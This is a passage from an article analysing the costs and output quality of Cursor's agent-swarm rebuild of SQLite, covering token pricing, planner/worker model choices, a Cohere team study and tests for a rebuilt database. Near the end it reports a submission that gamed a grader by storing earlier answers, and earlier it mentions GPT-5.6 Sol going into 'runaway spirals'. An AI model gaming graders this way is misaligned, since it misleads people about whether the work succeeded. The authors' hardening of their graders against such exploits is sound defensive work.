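| Opus 4.8 | $5.00 | $0.50 | $25.00 |
| Grok 4.5 | $2.00 | $0.50 | $6.00 |
| Composer 2.5 | $0.50 | $0.20 | $2.50 |

The Opus prices come from Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026), the GPT-5.5 prices from OpenAI and the Composer prices from Cursor. Zed, which resells access to models, recorded Anthropic's prices for Fable 5 in July. The Grok prices come from a later list, Cursor's *Models & Pricing*, and may have been different in July. Anthropic charges 25% more than its input price for text it stores for reuse.

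Most of an agent's tokens are cached input. Suppose a worker starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and code, and each step adds 1,000. Over 40 steps, the harness sends the model 1.18 million tokens, but only 49,000 of them are new and the other 96% are repeats.

Long conversations are therefore expensive. If the same worker carried on for 80 steps, the harness would send 3.96 million tokens, while two workers doing 40 steps each would need 2.36 million in total. Dividing the work saves money as long as the second worker doesn't spend too many steps gathering information the first already had. OpenAI also doubles the input price of GPT-5.5 for requests above 272,000 tokens. A single agent with a long conversation could exceed that threshold, but a worker with one narrow task rarely would.

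The GPT-5.5 run used 14.7 billion tokens, according to The Decoder, at an average of 72 cents per million. The list price is 50 cents per million for cached input and at least $5 for all other tokens. If Cursor paid list prices, at least 95% of the tokens were cached input, which is text repeated from earlier requests.

### Why the GPT-5.5 run cost so much

A run's bill is the number of tokens multiplied by the average price of a token. Comparing the cheapest graded run with the most expensive one in this way gives:

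| | Opus hybrid | GPT-5.5 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 2.6 billion | 14.7 billion | 5.7 |
| Average price per million | $0.515 | $0.719 | 1.4 |
| Total cost | $1,339 | $10,565 | 7.9 |

Most of the gap comes from the number of tokens. The GPT-5.5 run would have cost about $1,870 if it had used 2.6 billion tokens at its own average price. The 14.7 billion tokens it did use would still have cost about $7,570 at the hybrid's average price.

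Models divide text into tokens differently, so the counts aren't strictly comparable. Anthropic says its models since Opus 4.7 may use up to 35% more tokens than its earlier ones for the same text. Even if the counts were off by 35% in the least favourable direction, the GPT-5.5 run would still have used about 4.2 times as many tokens at 1.9 times the price.

Lin also gives the workers' share of these two bills. The planner figures below are what remains after subtracting it.

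| | Planner | Workers |
|---|---|---|
| Opus hybrid | $928 | $411 |
| GPT-5.5 in both roles | $1,192 | $9,373 |

The planners' bills were fairly similar. The workers account for $8,962, or 97%, of the $9,226 difference between the runs. The GPT-5.5 workers cost almost 23 times as much as the Composer workers.

List prices alone can't explain this difference in worker costs, though The Decoder attributes it "almost entirely to pricing". GPT-5.5 costs 10 times as much as Composer for new input, 12 times as much for output and 2.5 times as much for cached input. No combination of those could produce a 23-fold gap unless the GPT-5.5 workers also used more tokens.

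Lin says that workers used at least 69% of the tokens in every run. The GPT-5.5 workers must therefore have used between 10.1 and 14.7 billion tokens, and the Composer workers between 1.8 and 2.6 billion. This means the GPT-5.5 workers used 3.9 to 8.2 times as many tokens as the Composer workers, at 2.8 to 5.8 times the average price per token.

The bills narrow this range. Composer costs at least 20 cents per million tokens, so $411 buys at most 2.06 billion tokens, or 79% of the hybrid run's total. In the GPT-5.5 run, one model filled both roles, so the workers' share of the tokens was probably close to their 89% share of the cost. That suggests the GPT-5.5 workers used six or seven times as many tokens as the Composer workers, at three to four times the price, and that volume again contributed more than price to the difference in cost.

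This calculation does not seem to fit Lin's statement that Composer handled "the vast majority" of the tokens in the Opus hybrid, which sounds like more than 79%. If Composer's share was over 90%, Cursor must have charged its own run less than the public price for Composer.

Lin doesn't explain why GPT-5.5 used so many tokens. It may have written longer reasoning, redone more work or kept its workers in longer conversations. Using one model in both roles doesn't generally seem to require that many tokens. Grok 4.5 has the same cached price as GPT-5.5, and the $1,928 spent on it would buy at most 3.9 billion tokens at list price. Opus 4.8 costs almost the same per token as GPT-5.5 and did both jobs for less than half as much money.

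GPT-5.5 used an unusually large number of tokens on this task, so it is a poor stand-in for expensive models in general. Lin compares its $9,373 worker bill with Composer's $411 to show how much a cheaper worker can save, but much of that saving comes from avoiding that extra token use.

### Why the Fable hybrid cost more than the Opus hybrid

Fable 5 costs twice as much per token as Opus 4.8 for input, cached input and output. Yet Lin reports that it cost slightly less as a planner, because it used far fewer tokens. If both models split their tokens between input and output in about the same way, Fable used fewer than half as many as Opus.

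The Fable hybrid still cost $895 more in total, and all of the increase came from Composer, the cheaper model. The Fable planner cost less than $928, so the Composer workers must have cost more than $1,306, over three times as much as under the Opus planner.

One possible reason is that Fable wrote shorter instructions and left the workers to figure out more for themselves. Cutting a few tokens from a task description can cause a worker to read dozens of extra files. Another is that Fable assigned more work, since its engine was more than twice as long as the Opus-planned one. If worker costs had risen in proportion to the engine's length, they would have been about $877, which would explain roughly half of the increase. Vaguer instructions, more rework or chance could explain the rest.

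Cursor could find out from its records of the two runs. If workers used about the same number of tokens per task under both planners, Fable assigned more work. If the Fable workers used more tokens on similar tasks, the instructions are the more likely cause.

A planner's price per token is a poor predictor of what a run will cost. The same is true of single models. OpenAI doubled the list price when it replaced GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5, but actual costs rose by 49% to 92%, depending on input length, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 costs 49 to 92 percent more than its predecessor*. The newer model's responses were 19% to 34% shorter for inputs over 10,000 tokens, but 52% longer for inputs between 2,000 and 10,000 tokens.

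### How much of the work needs an expensive model

Lin argues that few moments in a large task need a frontier model, one of the most capable available. He lists these as the original division of the work, the design decisions and certain trade-offs. He writes that once a strong planner has turned these into explicit instructions, less expensive models "simply have to follow" them.

Both hybrid runs reached 100%, which is good evidence that Composer was strong enough to write the code. The two Opus runs show the savings most clearly because they used the same harness and planner model and differed only in the worker. Replacing Opus with Composer as the worker cut the cost from $5,153 to $1,339, or by 74%. In the two Fable runs, switching the worker to Composer cut the cost by 89%.

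Cursor graded the solo runs informally, so the databases behind these savings may not be equally good. If minisqlite is more complete than the Opus hybrid's database, some of the extra $3,814 paid for that completeness.

The Opus comparison probably also reflects more than price. If planning cost $928 in both runs, the Opus workers cost about $4,225, ten times as much as the Composer workers. Opus costs ten times as much as Composer for new input and output, but only 2.5 times as much for cached input, which made up most of the tokens. So the Opus workers probably used more tokens. Some of those tokens could have gone to extra checking that improved the code.

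Composer is also cheap for a strong model. In the May ranking where it came third, Artificial Analysis measured a cost of $0.44 per task for its fast version, compared with $4.10 and $4.82 for the two systems ahead of it. Lin's result therefore shows that a strong, cheap coding model can follow a frontier model's plan, but not that a weak one can. If a model "simply" has to follow instructions, it shouldn't need to rank near the top. A run with Opus planning and a much weaker worker would test whether a weak model is enough.

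The case for an expensive planner is weaker. Grok 4.5 did all the planning and coding for $1,928, which is $589 more than the Opus hybrid and $306 less than the Fable hybrid. With only one run of each, differences of that size could easily be due to chance. Grok isn't a weak planner, since it ranked only slightly below Opus 4.8 on general tests, but its output costs less than a quarter as much. For this task, using one moderately priced model in both roles cost about as much as pairing an expensive planner with a cheap coder.

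The most important run missing from Lin's report is one with Composer as the planner. If Composer had used as many planning tokens as Opus, planning would have cost between $93 and $371 at list prices, and the whole run between about $500 and $780. A score of 100% would have shown that rebuilding SQLite didn't need a frontier planner, while a much lower score would have been the best evidence for Lin's argument. Lin says Cursor would like to test every combination of planner and worker, and *Cursor Agent Swarms* lists the untested combinations among its caveats.

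Lin's argument also doesn't fully match the way Cursor chose its models. He writes about moments that need a frontier model, but the harness assigns models by role. A planner spends some of its time on routine instructions, and a worker's task sometimes depends on a difficult decision. Choosing a model for each request might fit the argument better. Cursor Router, a feature Cursor sells to business customers, does this, with settings that favour either lower cost or greater capability. Lin doesn't report using it in the swarm.

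### A study in which the expensive model wrote the code

In October 2026, researchers at Cohere, another AI company, published *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, a much broader comparison of team designs that used all 200 ProgramBench tasks. A lead agent split up each task, gave parts to workers and combined the results.

The researchers mainly used three OpenAI models: GPT-5.6 Sol, the cheaper Terra and the much cheaper Luna. Sol cost $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, while Luna cost $0.20 and $1.20. They varied which models filled the roles, how many workers there were, and whether the workers helped with planning, writing the code or checking it. To compare designs, they calculated how much each improved on a single agent for the extra money:

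η = (R − R_solo) / (C − C_solo)

Here R is the team's average score, C is its cost, and R_solo and C_solo are the same figures for one agent working alone. η is in points per extra $100.

Teams of only Sol agents scored higher than a single Sol agent but cost three to seven times as much. When the workers helped only with planning, the team scored as well as when they helped throughout, at half the cost. The value of η was 3.8 for planning and at most 2.4 for anything else.

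The researchers then replaced the Sol workers with Luna. With 16 Luna workers helping Sol to plan, the 17-agent team came within 1.4 points of an all-Sol team of about five agents, at 70% lower cost. The 17-agent team ran the 200 tasks only once. In the designs the researchers repeated, the average score had a standard deviation of up to 1.4 points between runs, so the two teams may have been equally good.

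This arrangement is nearly the reverse of Cursor's. The Luna agents ran the original program, tried different inputs and reported what they found, and Sol then wrote and checked the code. When the researchers had Luna write the code instead, the team did worse than Sol alone and cost more, with η at −12. Luna's failure as a coder seems to contradict Composer's success.

The tasks explain part of the difference. A ProgramBench agent has to discover much of a program's behaviour by running it, and 16 cheap agents can try far more inputs than one expensive agent. SQLite's manual already describes the behaviour, so Cursor's planners had less to discover and the swarm could put most of its effort into writing code. On Commit0, a benchmark that supplies the file layout and empty functions to fill in, the researchers found that workers helped most by writing code. That test had only 16 tasks, and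 the models were already close to the maximum score.

The harnesses differ as well. In the Cohere study, extra coding workers split the program into more files, and the lead agent had to fit all the files together. Cursor uses separate agents to review code and settle conflicts, and its planners don't write code. Composer may also be better at coding than Luna, but neither study compares them.

Both studies put a strong model in charge, and the Cohere study measured how much that helped. When all the workers were Luna, changing the lead from Luna to Terra raised the team's score by 20.9%, and changing it from Terra to Sol raised it by another 15.4%. A team with a Terra lead and Luna workers still scored 10.3% below Sol working alone. These gains are better evidence for Lin's expensive planner than anything in the SQLite runs. But in some of these teams the lead also wrote code, so a stronger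 lead may have helped partly by coding better.

### What the same runs would cost a customer

Lin doesn't say whether his totals use public prices, and a customer could pay more than he reports. Composer has a faster version, which Cursor says is just as capable and is the default in its products. It costs $3 for input, $0.50 for cached input and $15 for output, at least 2.5 times the standard prices. At those rates, the same worker tokens in the Opus hybrid would have cost at least $1,028 instead of $411, and the whole run would have cost at least $1,956, slightly more than the Grok run.

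Cursor's business customers also pay a fee of $0.25 per million tokens on most models from other companies, according to its current price list. The fee would come to $3,675 for the GPT-5.5 run's 14.7 billion tokens. Lin's total of $10,565 can't include it if Cursor paid list prices for the model itself, because the remaining $6,890 wouldn't cover that many tokens even if all were cached. The fee doesn't apply to Composer or Grok, so it widens the price gap between Cursor's models and those of other companies.

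Price changes since July have narrowed that gap. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists prices of $8 for input and $40 for output, a fifth less than Fable 5's. The price of cached input fell from $1 to $0.20, the same as Composer 2.5's.

This matters a great deal to a swarm. A million worker tokens might consist of 970,000 cached input, 20,000 new input and 10,000 output, a division that would fit the Composer workers' bill if they used 69% of the hybrid run's tokens. Leaving aside the surcharge for storing text, those tokens would cost $1.67 with Fable 5, $0.75 with Fable 5.2 and $0.23 with Composer. Fable's price has fallen from about seven times Composer's to a little over three times. If Cursor repeated the experiment now, a cheap worker would probably still save money, but much less per token.

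### The abandoned GPT-5.6 Sol runs and other costs left out

Cursor dropped its first choice of frontier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, because it had no time to adjust the prompts. Lin says Sol seemed more sensitive than the other models to literal wording and emphasis in its instructions, and that it went into "runaway spirals" unlike anything the others produced. An instruction such as "ALWAYS look for further improvements" (an invented example) might lead one model to check its work and another to keep rewriting the same file.

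The trouble probably came from combining Sol with Cursor's prompts. In the Cohere study, Sol led teams through all 200 tasks, although no team had more than 17 agents. By October, Sol was cheaper than GPT-5.5 for input, cached input and output. A frontier model working alone might therefore have cost much less in a version of Cursor's harness with suitable prompts.

Lin doesn't say how many runs Cursor attempted with Sol or what they cost. A company repeating the experiment would have to pay for its failed runs too. If half of its attempts failed and each failure cost as much as a success, a finished database would cost twice as much as the successful run alone.

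He also leaves out the cost of developing the harness and its version control system. If two engineers worked on them for three months at $20,000 a month each, that would cost $120,000, about 90 times as much as the cheapest run. Spread over 100 projects, it would add $1,200 to each, almost as much as the Opus hybrid's tokens. These figures are guesses, and Cursor's real costs were probably higher. Lin also doesn't say whether he counted the cost of the computers that compiled and ran the code.

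Lin divides the token bills only between planners and workers. The swarm also includes reviewers and agents that settle conflicts, but he does not say where he counted them. He also does not say whether the totals run to the four-hour cutoff or only until a database reached 100%. His chart shows the "cost to rebuild SQLite", which suggests that the totals cover the whole run.

For most companies, the largest omitted cost would be the time people spend checking the result. An engineer who reviews 200 lines an hour and costs $100 an hour would need about 23 hours to read the Opus hybrid's engine, at a cost of about $2,300, which is more than the agents cost. Reviewing the Fable hybrid's engine would take about 50 hours and cost $5,000, while the old swarm's much longer Fable engine would take over 320 hours and cost about $32,000. If someone has to read all the code, the new harness could save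 more by keeping the program short than Cursor saved by choosing cheaper models.

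## Checking whether the result is a usable database

Reading the whole engine could cost more than building it, so most companies would begin by testing it. The only test results Cursor has published are the sqllogictest grades. A perfect grade means a database returned the right rows for a very large number of queries. It doesn't measure how the database handles a power loss during a write, two programs using the same file, or a table growing to a million rows.

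### What a perfect grade covers

DoltHub, which makes a SQL database called Dolt, tests every release against 5.9 million sqllogictest queries. Many combine random conditions nested several levels deep, which would be hard to work out by hand. DoltHub says the suite has exposed many faults in its query logic before customers ran into them. Passing the whole suite would be a demanding test of how a rebuilt engine filters rows and joins tables.

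A database that passes sqllogictest can still give wrong answers. SQLite has to pass it before each release, yet the researcher Manuel Rigger has found many queries that SQLite answered wrongly, according to *How SQLite Is Tested*. Most of them involved obscure conversions between types of value. Sqllogictest is deliberately weak at testing these because it is meant to check query logic. SQLite's developers advise test writers to use small integers, short strings and a few common column types. Scripts can't contain Unicode, so an engine could mishandle every accented letter and still score 100%.

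Every script also begins with an empty database, so the engine never has to open a file that another program wrote or that a crash left half-finished. Scripts can repeat queries with indexes added and removed to check that the indexes don't change the results. But an engine that ignored its indexes and read every row would also pass that check.

Six gaps matter most to anyone who wants to put such a database into an application:

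| Outside sqllogictest's scope | What a user might notice | How SQLite's developers test it |
|---|---|---|
| Crash recovery | Half of a change survives a power failure | Simulated crashes |
| Locking between processes | Two programs overwrite each other's data | A stress test with several processes |
| Damaged files | The program crashes or shows wrong data | Files with altered bytes |
| Lack of memory | The whole application stops | Memory requests that fail on purpose |
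| The C interface | Existing programs can't use the database | A suite that calls only the published functions |
| Speed | A simple lookup takes seconds | A standard workload |

### How SQLite's developers test it

SQLite's developers have 92 million lines of test code and scripts, 590 times as many as the library has. Most of them are probably sqllogictest data, in which every expected value has its own line. The two suites that simulate crashes and other faults probably make up only about 2% of the total, so Cursor would have to copy less of the testing than the ratio implies.

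SQLite's developers use four test systems. While working on the code, they rely mainly on the TCL tests, named after a scripting language. These have 51,445 cases, many of which run repeatedly with different settings. TH3, a proprietary suite, has 50,362 cases and runs about 2.4 million variations of them in a full-coverage test. The third is sqllogictest, and the fourth, dbsqlfuzz, randomly alters queries and database files at the same time to look for crashes and other misbehaviour. A release has to pass all four on several platforms, and the developers also work through a checklist of about 200 items by hand.

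Cursor graded its databases with one of SQLite's four test harnesses. It could add the TCL tests, which are in the public domain, but they call SQLite through 27,200 lines of C code. A rebuild without a C interface would need an adapter to run them.

TH3's tests cover every branch in SQLite's core. Suppose a sorting function contains the line `if is_null && nulls_first`. One test that reaches this line is enough for statement coverage, which most projects use. Branch coverage needs three tests: one with an ordinary value, one with a NULL that should come last, and one with a NULL that should come first. SQLite also meets a related standard that requires each condition to affect the outcome on its own. Voss's *Six Bugs That Never Existed* traces that standard to the certification of aircraft software and dates SQLite's compliance to 2009.

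The developers test the tests as well. A script alters one branch at a time in the compiled program, so that it always or never jumps, and checks that at least one test then fails. If every test still passes, either the branch does nothing useful or the tests are too weak. (Some branches only make the program faster, and the developers mark those so the script skips them.)

Full coverage doesn't rule out mistakes. In October 2024 Big Sleep, a bug-hunting AI agent from Google, found a memory error in a development version of SQLite, in code where 150 CPU-hours of fuzzing had found nothing. Voss treats that code as fully covered, but it was in an extension, which SQLite's coverage figure leaves out. The bug reports that followed version 3.53.0 in April 2026 are a better example. People using AI tools sent in a rush of them, and one of the next three patch releases consisted mostly of fixes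 for faults that AI had found. If SQLite still had faults like these, an engine that has passed one of the four test systems probably has many more.

Much of the testing simulates failures outside the engine, such as memory shortages and disk errors. To simulate a memory shortage, the harness makes the first memory request in an operation fail and checks that SQLite handles the error. It then repeats the operation with the second request failing, then the third, until the operation finishes before reaching the request set to fail. A similar loop tests disk errors. The memory test would be particularly useful for a rebuild in Rust, because Rust's standard lists and strings by default end the whole program when memory runs out. SQLite runs inside other programs, so a contacts app using a rebuild that kept this default would close.

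### One crash test, step by step

Nobody can pull a plug millions of times, so the developers simulate power failures. TH3 does it with a pretend disk that exists only in memory. Take a transaction, a group of changes that must all happen together, which moves $40 from an account with $100 to an empty one:

1. TH3 creates the database on the pretend disk and sets the disk to copy its entire contents after the first disk operation.
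2. SQLite runs the transfer. The disk makes its copy partway through, and the transfer continues to the end.
3. TH3 restores the copy, so the files are as they were at that early moment. It then adds random damage of the kind a power failure causes.
4. SQLite opens the database. If it finds a journal from the unfinished transfer, it puts the original pages back.
5. TH3 checks that the file is sound and reads the balances. $100 and $0 is correct, because the transfer never happened, and so is $60 and $40. If the balances are $60 and $0, the money has vanished and SQLite has failed.
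6. TH3 repeats steps 3 to 5 with different damage. It then starts again with the copy made after the second disk operation, then the third, until the transfer finishes before any copy.

If the transfer needs 30 disk operations and TH3 tries ten kinds of damage after each, it simulates 300 crashes for this one transaction. Other tests add a second fault during recovery, such as a disk error while SQLite restores the old pages.

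The TCL tests also check the order of writes. SQLite must save the original page in the journal, and make sure it has reached the disk, before overwriting that page in the database. An engine that reverses this order works until the power fails between the two writes, which leaves the new page on the disk and no copy of the old one. A special disk layer checks every write and stops the test if SQLite breaks this rule.

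### What is known about minisqlite

Outsiders can inspect only one of the databases, minisqlite. It comes from the Opus 4.8 solo run and isn't among the four with perfect grades. Lin gives no score for it. He says "we have not done a deeper manual analysis" and invites readers to report what they find.

*Cursor Rewrites SQLite*, which gave the figures of 200,000 lines and 14 crates, also reports 5,650 tests and lists four missing parts. It refers to the discussion in the repository's Issue #1 for details. The article was wrong about the merge conflicts, so anyone considering minisqlite would do well to check the list against the code.

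Minisqlite has no command-line tool, so nobody can open a database and type queries without writing a small program. It also lacks SQLite's C interface, the set of functions through which programs in Python, Swift and most other languages use SQLite. An existing phone app therefore couldn't switch to minisqlite without changes to its code.

The third is prepared statements, which let a program give the engine a query with a blank in it, such as `SELECT title FROM books WHERE author = ?`, and supply the author separately. The engine can parse the query once and run it thousands of times. It also won't run the author's name as part of the command. Without prepared statements, programmers have to paste values into the query text, and someone who types SQL into a search box may then be able to read or delete other data.

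The last is locking between processes. Minisqlite coordinates threads (parallel strands of work) inside one program, but it doesn't take operating-system locks that other programs would see, so a second program can write to the file at the same time. According to SQLite's *How To Corrupt An SQLite Database File*, such incompatible changes can damage the file. The risk remains even if the second program uses real SQLite, because SQLite's locks only work if the other program checks them.

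None of these omissions would lower a sqllogictest grade. SQLite's documentation covers all four subjects, so the omissions also leave the assigned task incomplete, unless Cursor's instructions or its copy of the documentation excluded those subjects. The omissions seem to conflict with Lin's statement that reviewers confirmed an even build after each run, though he may have meant only the graded runs.

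Minisqlite is also far larger than the hybrids, for which Lin reports a few thousand lines of engine code. Tests probably explain much of the difference, since Rust programmers often keep them in the same files as the code. The 5,650 tests would take up about 85,000 lines if they averaged 15 lines each, which is a guess. Blank lines and comments made up 13% of the engine that Kyars's six agents wrote. If their share is the same in minisqlite, removing them and the tests would leave about 100,000 lines of working code, more than 20 times the size of the Opus hybrid's engine.

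The change of worker model, extra features or Lin's definition of engine code may account for the rest. Anyone with the repository can check whether the definition matters by counting the lines in each crate separately. Lin's definition explains most of the gap if the crates that plan and run queries have 5,000 to 10,000 lines in total. If they have 60,000, the solo run either produced much more code for the same job or did a bigger job.

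### A correct answer, 20,171 times slower

Nobody appears to have published speed measurements of minisqlite. Vagabond Research's March 2026 benchmark covers FrankenSQLite, an unrelated 576,000-line rewrite that a single developer produced with AI, but it shows the kind of fault a database can have even when its answers are correct.

The benchmark looked up 100 rows by their primary key, the column that identifies each row. SQLite took 0.09 milliseconds and FrankenSQLite took 1,815.43, which is 20,171 times as long.

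SQLite gives every row a number, the rowid, and arranges each table's B-tree by it. If a programmer declares a column as `id INTEGER PRIMARY KEY`, that column becomes another name for the rowid. These two queries should therefore be equally fast:

```
SELECT name FROM test WHERE rowid = 5
SELECT name FROM test WHERE id = 5
```

FrankenSQLite has a B-tree with a working search function, but its query planner uses that function only if the column's name is `rowid`, `_rowid_` or `oid`. The program records that `id` is the primary key, but the planner doesn't check this, so the second query, which looks up a row by `id`, reads every row in the table. Both queries return the same name, so a test that compares answers passes. A test of the B-tree alone also passes, because the search function works.

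The missing check isn't the only cause. Reading all 100 rows for each of 100 lookups takes 10,000 comparisons, while searching the tree takes about 700, so the check explains a 14-fold difference, far less than the 20,171-fold one. FrankenSQLite also does a lot of unnecessary work for every query. It translates the query again each time, copies a whole page whenever it reads one, and rebuilds its description of the tables after each statement that commits on its own. Even its best result, inserting rows in one large transaction, was 298 times slower than SQLite. Vagabond Research points out that most of these choices look cautious in isolation, which makes them hard to spot in a code review.

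The missing check would matter more on bigger tables. In a table with a million rows, the engine would read every row for each lookup, while a search would need about 20 comparisons.

The developer later claimed that FrankenSQLite could write 3.9 times faster than SQLite by letting several threads write at once. A follow-up in April, Vagabond Research's *20K LOC/Day Won’t Save You. They’ll Just Stack Plausibility*, examined the benchmark behind that claim. Each thread had written to its own table, so the threads never competed for the same data. Every row was also its own transaction, so SQLite had to complete a full commit for each one. When threads shared a table, FrankenSQLite was about 1,000 times slower than SQLite.

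In a timing test of FrankenSQLite, four threads each made a change and then waited 100 milliseconds before finishing. If they had worked at the same time, the test would have taken about 100 milliseconds. It took about 400, because all disk access went through a single lock and the threads had to take turns. In another test, four threads withdrew money from five shared accounts. PostgreSQL, another database, detected 26 conflicts, while FrankenSQLite detected none because threads that take turns can't conflict. No account went below zero, but its elaborate code for handling conflicts was not needed.

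FrankenSQLite passed all 15,647 of its tests, but they checked each layer of the program separately, and the faults were in the connections between layers. One file of tests for simultaneous writing contained a comment that the feature was not yet connected. The 5,650 tests for minisqlite could have the same gap, so they are weak evidence that it works until someone examines what they test. FrankenSQLite may have improved since the spring benchmarks, which may not cover version 0.3.3 of its B-tree package, listed in docs.rs' *fsqlite-btree*.

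### Six tests before anyone relies on it

A company that wants to use a swarm-built database can test it against real SQLite, which Cursor's agents weren't allowed to do. The tests below start with the one that takes the least effort, and each comes after any it depends on. For minisqlite, someone would first have to write a small program that passes queries to the engine and prints the results.

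Start with differential queries, meaning the same queries on both databases with a comparison of the answers. Sqllogictest has already covered ordinary filters and joins, so this test should concentrate on text in other languages, very large numbers, mixed types, dates and commands that ought to fail. These examples are likely traps for a program written in Rust:

| Query | SQLite's answer | A likely wrong answer |
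|---|---|---|
| `SELECT 9223372036854775807 + 1` | about 9.22 × 10¹⁸, as a decimal number | −9223372036854775808, or a crash |
| `SELECT upper('é')` | é | É |
| `SELECT '1' < 2` | 0 (false) | 1 (true) |

The first number is the largest integer SQLite can store. When a sum exceeds it, SQLite switches to a decimal number, while ordinary Rust arithmetic wraps round to the lowest negative number or stops the program, depending on the compiler settings. In the second query, a standard build of SQLite capitalizes only the unaccented letters A to Z, but Rust's usual function also capitalizes the é. In the third, SQLite compares the values without converting them, and it ranks any text above any number. If the 2 came from a numeric column, SQLite would first convert the '1' to a number, and the answer would be 1.

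Any difference in a value, its type or a required row order counts as a failure until someone finds an explanation in the manual. So does an error from only one of the two databases. Rows can come back in a different order if the query didn't ask for one.

The next test is whether the rebuild and real SQLite can use each other's files. Real SQLite creates a database with several tables, indexes, deleted rows and some text too long for one page, and the rebuild opens it and reads every row. Then the rebuild changes the file and real SQLite opens it again. SQLite's `PRAGMA integrity_check` command checks for structural damage and prints `ok` if it finds none. The obvious failures are a file that won't open and missing rows. A message that an index lacks an entry for some row is a subtler failure, because only queries that use the index will miss that row.

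The exchange should include a database that real SQLite was changing when it crashed, together with its journal. SQLite's developers call a journal left this way a hot journal and treat it as part of the database's state. If the rebuild ignores the journal, it will open the file without reporting an error and show a partially written change.

The third test is to kill the program in the middle of a write. SQLite's developers promise that a transaction happens completely or not at all, even if the program crashes or the power fails. To test a rebuild, one program can move random amounts between 100 accounts that hold $100,000 in total. It numbers each transfer, stores the number in the database as part of the transfer, and writes it to a separate log once the database confirms the change. A second program kills the first at a random moment, reopens the database, checks it, and repeats the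 cycle, perhaps a thousand times.

If the balances no longer add up to $100,000, the engine has saved only half of a transfer. If the log contains a transfer that the database lacks, the engine confirmed a change and then lost it. Running `PRAGMA integrity_check` in real SQLite may also find damage that the rebuild misses, but real SQLite must first be able to read the rebuild's files.

Killing the program is a weaker test than cutting the power, because the operating system still writes out any data it has already accepted. An engine that never flushes its data to disk can therefore pass repeated kill tests but still fail when the power is cut. Detecting this requires a simulated disk like TH3's, which can discard writes that the engine hasn't flushed.

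In the fourth test, two processes write to one file. Real SQLite lets only one write at a time. As *sqlite concurrent writes and database is locked errors* explains, a program that begins a transaction with `BEGIN IMMEDIATE` blocks other such writes until it commits. The other program has to wait or gets a "database is locked" error. In the test, each process adds 1 to the same stored number 10,000 times, retrying whenever the database is locked.

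The number should end at 20,000. If it ends lower, at 19,214 for example, the processes sometimes read the same value and one overwrote the other's addition. The test also fails if the file is damaged or the two processes wait for each other forever. The tester should repeat the run with real SQLite in one of the two processes, since a rebuild might use locks that only its own copies recognize. If the account of its missing locks is right, minisqlite isn't built to pass this test. A company could still use it in an application where only one process ever opens the file, as long as nobody later adds a backup program that also opens the file.

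The fifth test is a speed table. The tester measures each operation on both databases with 100, 10,000 and a million rows, and divides the rebuild's time by SQLite's:

| Operation | Sign of a fault |
|---|---|
| Find one row by primary key | The ratio rises steeply with the number of rows |
| Find rows through an index | The ratio rises steeply with the number of rows |
| Join two tables | Time or memory use jumps on small tables |
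| Insert 1,000 rows in one transaction | The ratio is far higher than for other operations |
| Insert 1,000 rows one at a time | The rebuild is much faster than SQLite |

A rebuild that takes three times as long as SQLite at every size might be good enough for a bookmarks list. If it takes 3 times as long with 100 rows but 20,000 times as long with a million, it is probably reading whole tables. Comparing `WHERE id = 5` with `WHERE rowid = 5` would show within minutes whether minisqlite has the same fault as FrankenSQLite. The results table should also record memory use, because FrankenSQLite crashed on a join of 375 rows after using 12.3 gigabytes.

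The last row of the table should be read the opposite way, because a rebuild that is much faster than SQLite at separate inserts may not be waiting for the disk. SQLite is slow at these because it waits for the disk after each one. SQLite's developers compare versions by counting processor cycles, which depend less than running times on what else the computer is doing. But cycle counts would leave out time spent waiting for the disk, so a comparison with a rebuild needs both cycle counts and running times.

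Fuzzing comes last because it can go on indefinitely. A fuzzer randomly changes valid queries and database files and keeps the versions that make the program do something new. SQLite's developers run their fuzzer, dbsqlfuzz, continuously on about 16 processor cores and test at least 500 million cases a day. A company could write its own fuzzer for the rebuild and run it for a week on a similar rented machine.

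A database should usually report an error when it reads a damaged file, although some altered bytes only change the stored data and leave the file valid. It fails the test if it crashes, loops forever or uses memory without limit. Outside blocks marked as unsafe, Rust prevents most of the memory errors that let attackers take over a C program, but a Rust program can still crash when a page refers to a position that doesn't exist. The tester should keep every input that causes a failure and run it again after each change to the code, as SQLite's developers do with a few thousand of their most interesting cases.

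AI agents can search for faults too, as Big Sleep did, but someone has to check what they report. According to Voss, SQLite's developers received six vulnerability reports in 2026 that they couldn't reproduce and attributed to AI hallucination. Each one still took time to investigate. A company can avoid much of that work by accepting a report only if it includes a query or file that makes the database fail.

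## Deciding whether a swarm suits another project

Nearly all of those tests compare the rebuild with real SQLite. Few projects have a trusted program that gives the right answer in every case. The SQLite rebuild also had a complete manual that didn't change during the run, a compiler that reported many errors at once, parts that different agents could build, and an objective grade. A company considering a swarm for other work should check which of these its project has and what could replace the rest.

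### Four conditions and their substitutes

Agents guess when a specification leaves something out. Suppose a booking system's specification lets customers cancel but doesn't mention refunds. The agents building payments, emails and accounts each need an answer, and they may choose three different ones. If a planner decides for all of them, the program will be consistent but possibly wrong. Gaps like this are common. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng et al., 2026) reports that when OpenAI had people check a sample of the repair tasks in SWE-bench, they flagged 38.3% as underspecified. If a project has no manual, agents can work from a public standard, or run an existing program and copy what it does. If the requirements are still changing, a team can freeze one part that it understands well and give the agents only that.

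Several of Cursor's remedies for collisions depend on the compiler. In plain Python, an agent can change a function's arguments without causing any error until the program runs a line that calls the function. Agents whose code broke would get no message and never see the comment explaining the change. A type checker, which looks for such mismatches without running the program, restores much of this warning, as do fast tests that run on every change. If the tests take an hour and 100 agents each submit two changes in that time, any of 200 changes could have caused a failure.

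Work that can't be divided is a poor fit for a swarm, however good the specification is. If half of a job has to happen in a fixed order, even an unlimited number of agents can at most halve the time. One agent can sometimes make such work easier to divide by building the core first and defining how the other parts will connect to it.

Without an objective grade, a company has to rely on the agents' own reports of success. The grade could be based on recorded inputs and outputs from an old system, a published test suite, or cases written by someone outside the project and kept away from the agents. The grader also needs protection from submissions that exploit its flaws. Zeng and colleagues attacked their own graders while developing them, and one submission appeared to speed up an encryption function 194-fold by storing earlier answers, while the genuine solution sped it up 38-fold. Some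 qualities, such as whether a screen is pleasant to use, need human judges, and progress then depends on how quickly they can review the results.

### Is the specification the new unit of work?

In Lin's account, autocomplete let engineers work on a line at a time, early models on a block, and agents on a file or a feature. He argues that a swarm lets them work on the whole specification. He compares the swarm to a compiler that turns intent into code through the levels of its task tree, but concedes that a compiler preserves meaning at every step, while a swarm has only some probability of doing so. If each of five levels passed on 98% of the meaning, about 90% would reach the code.

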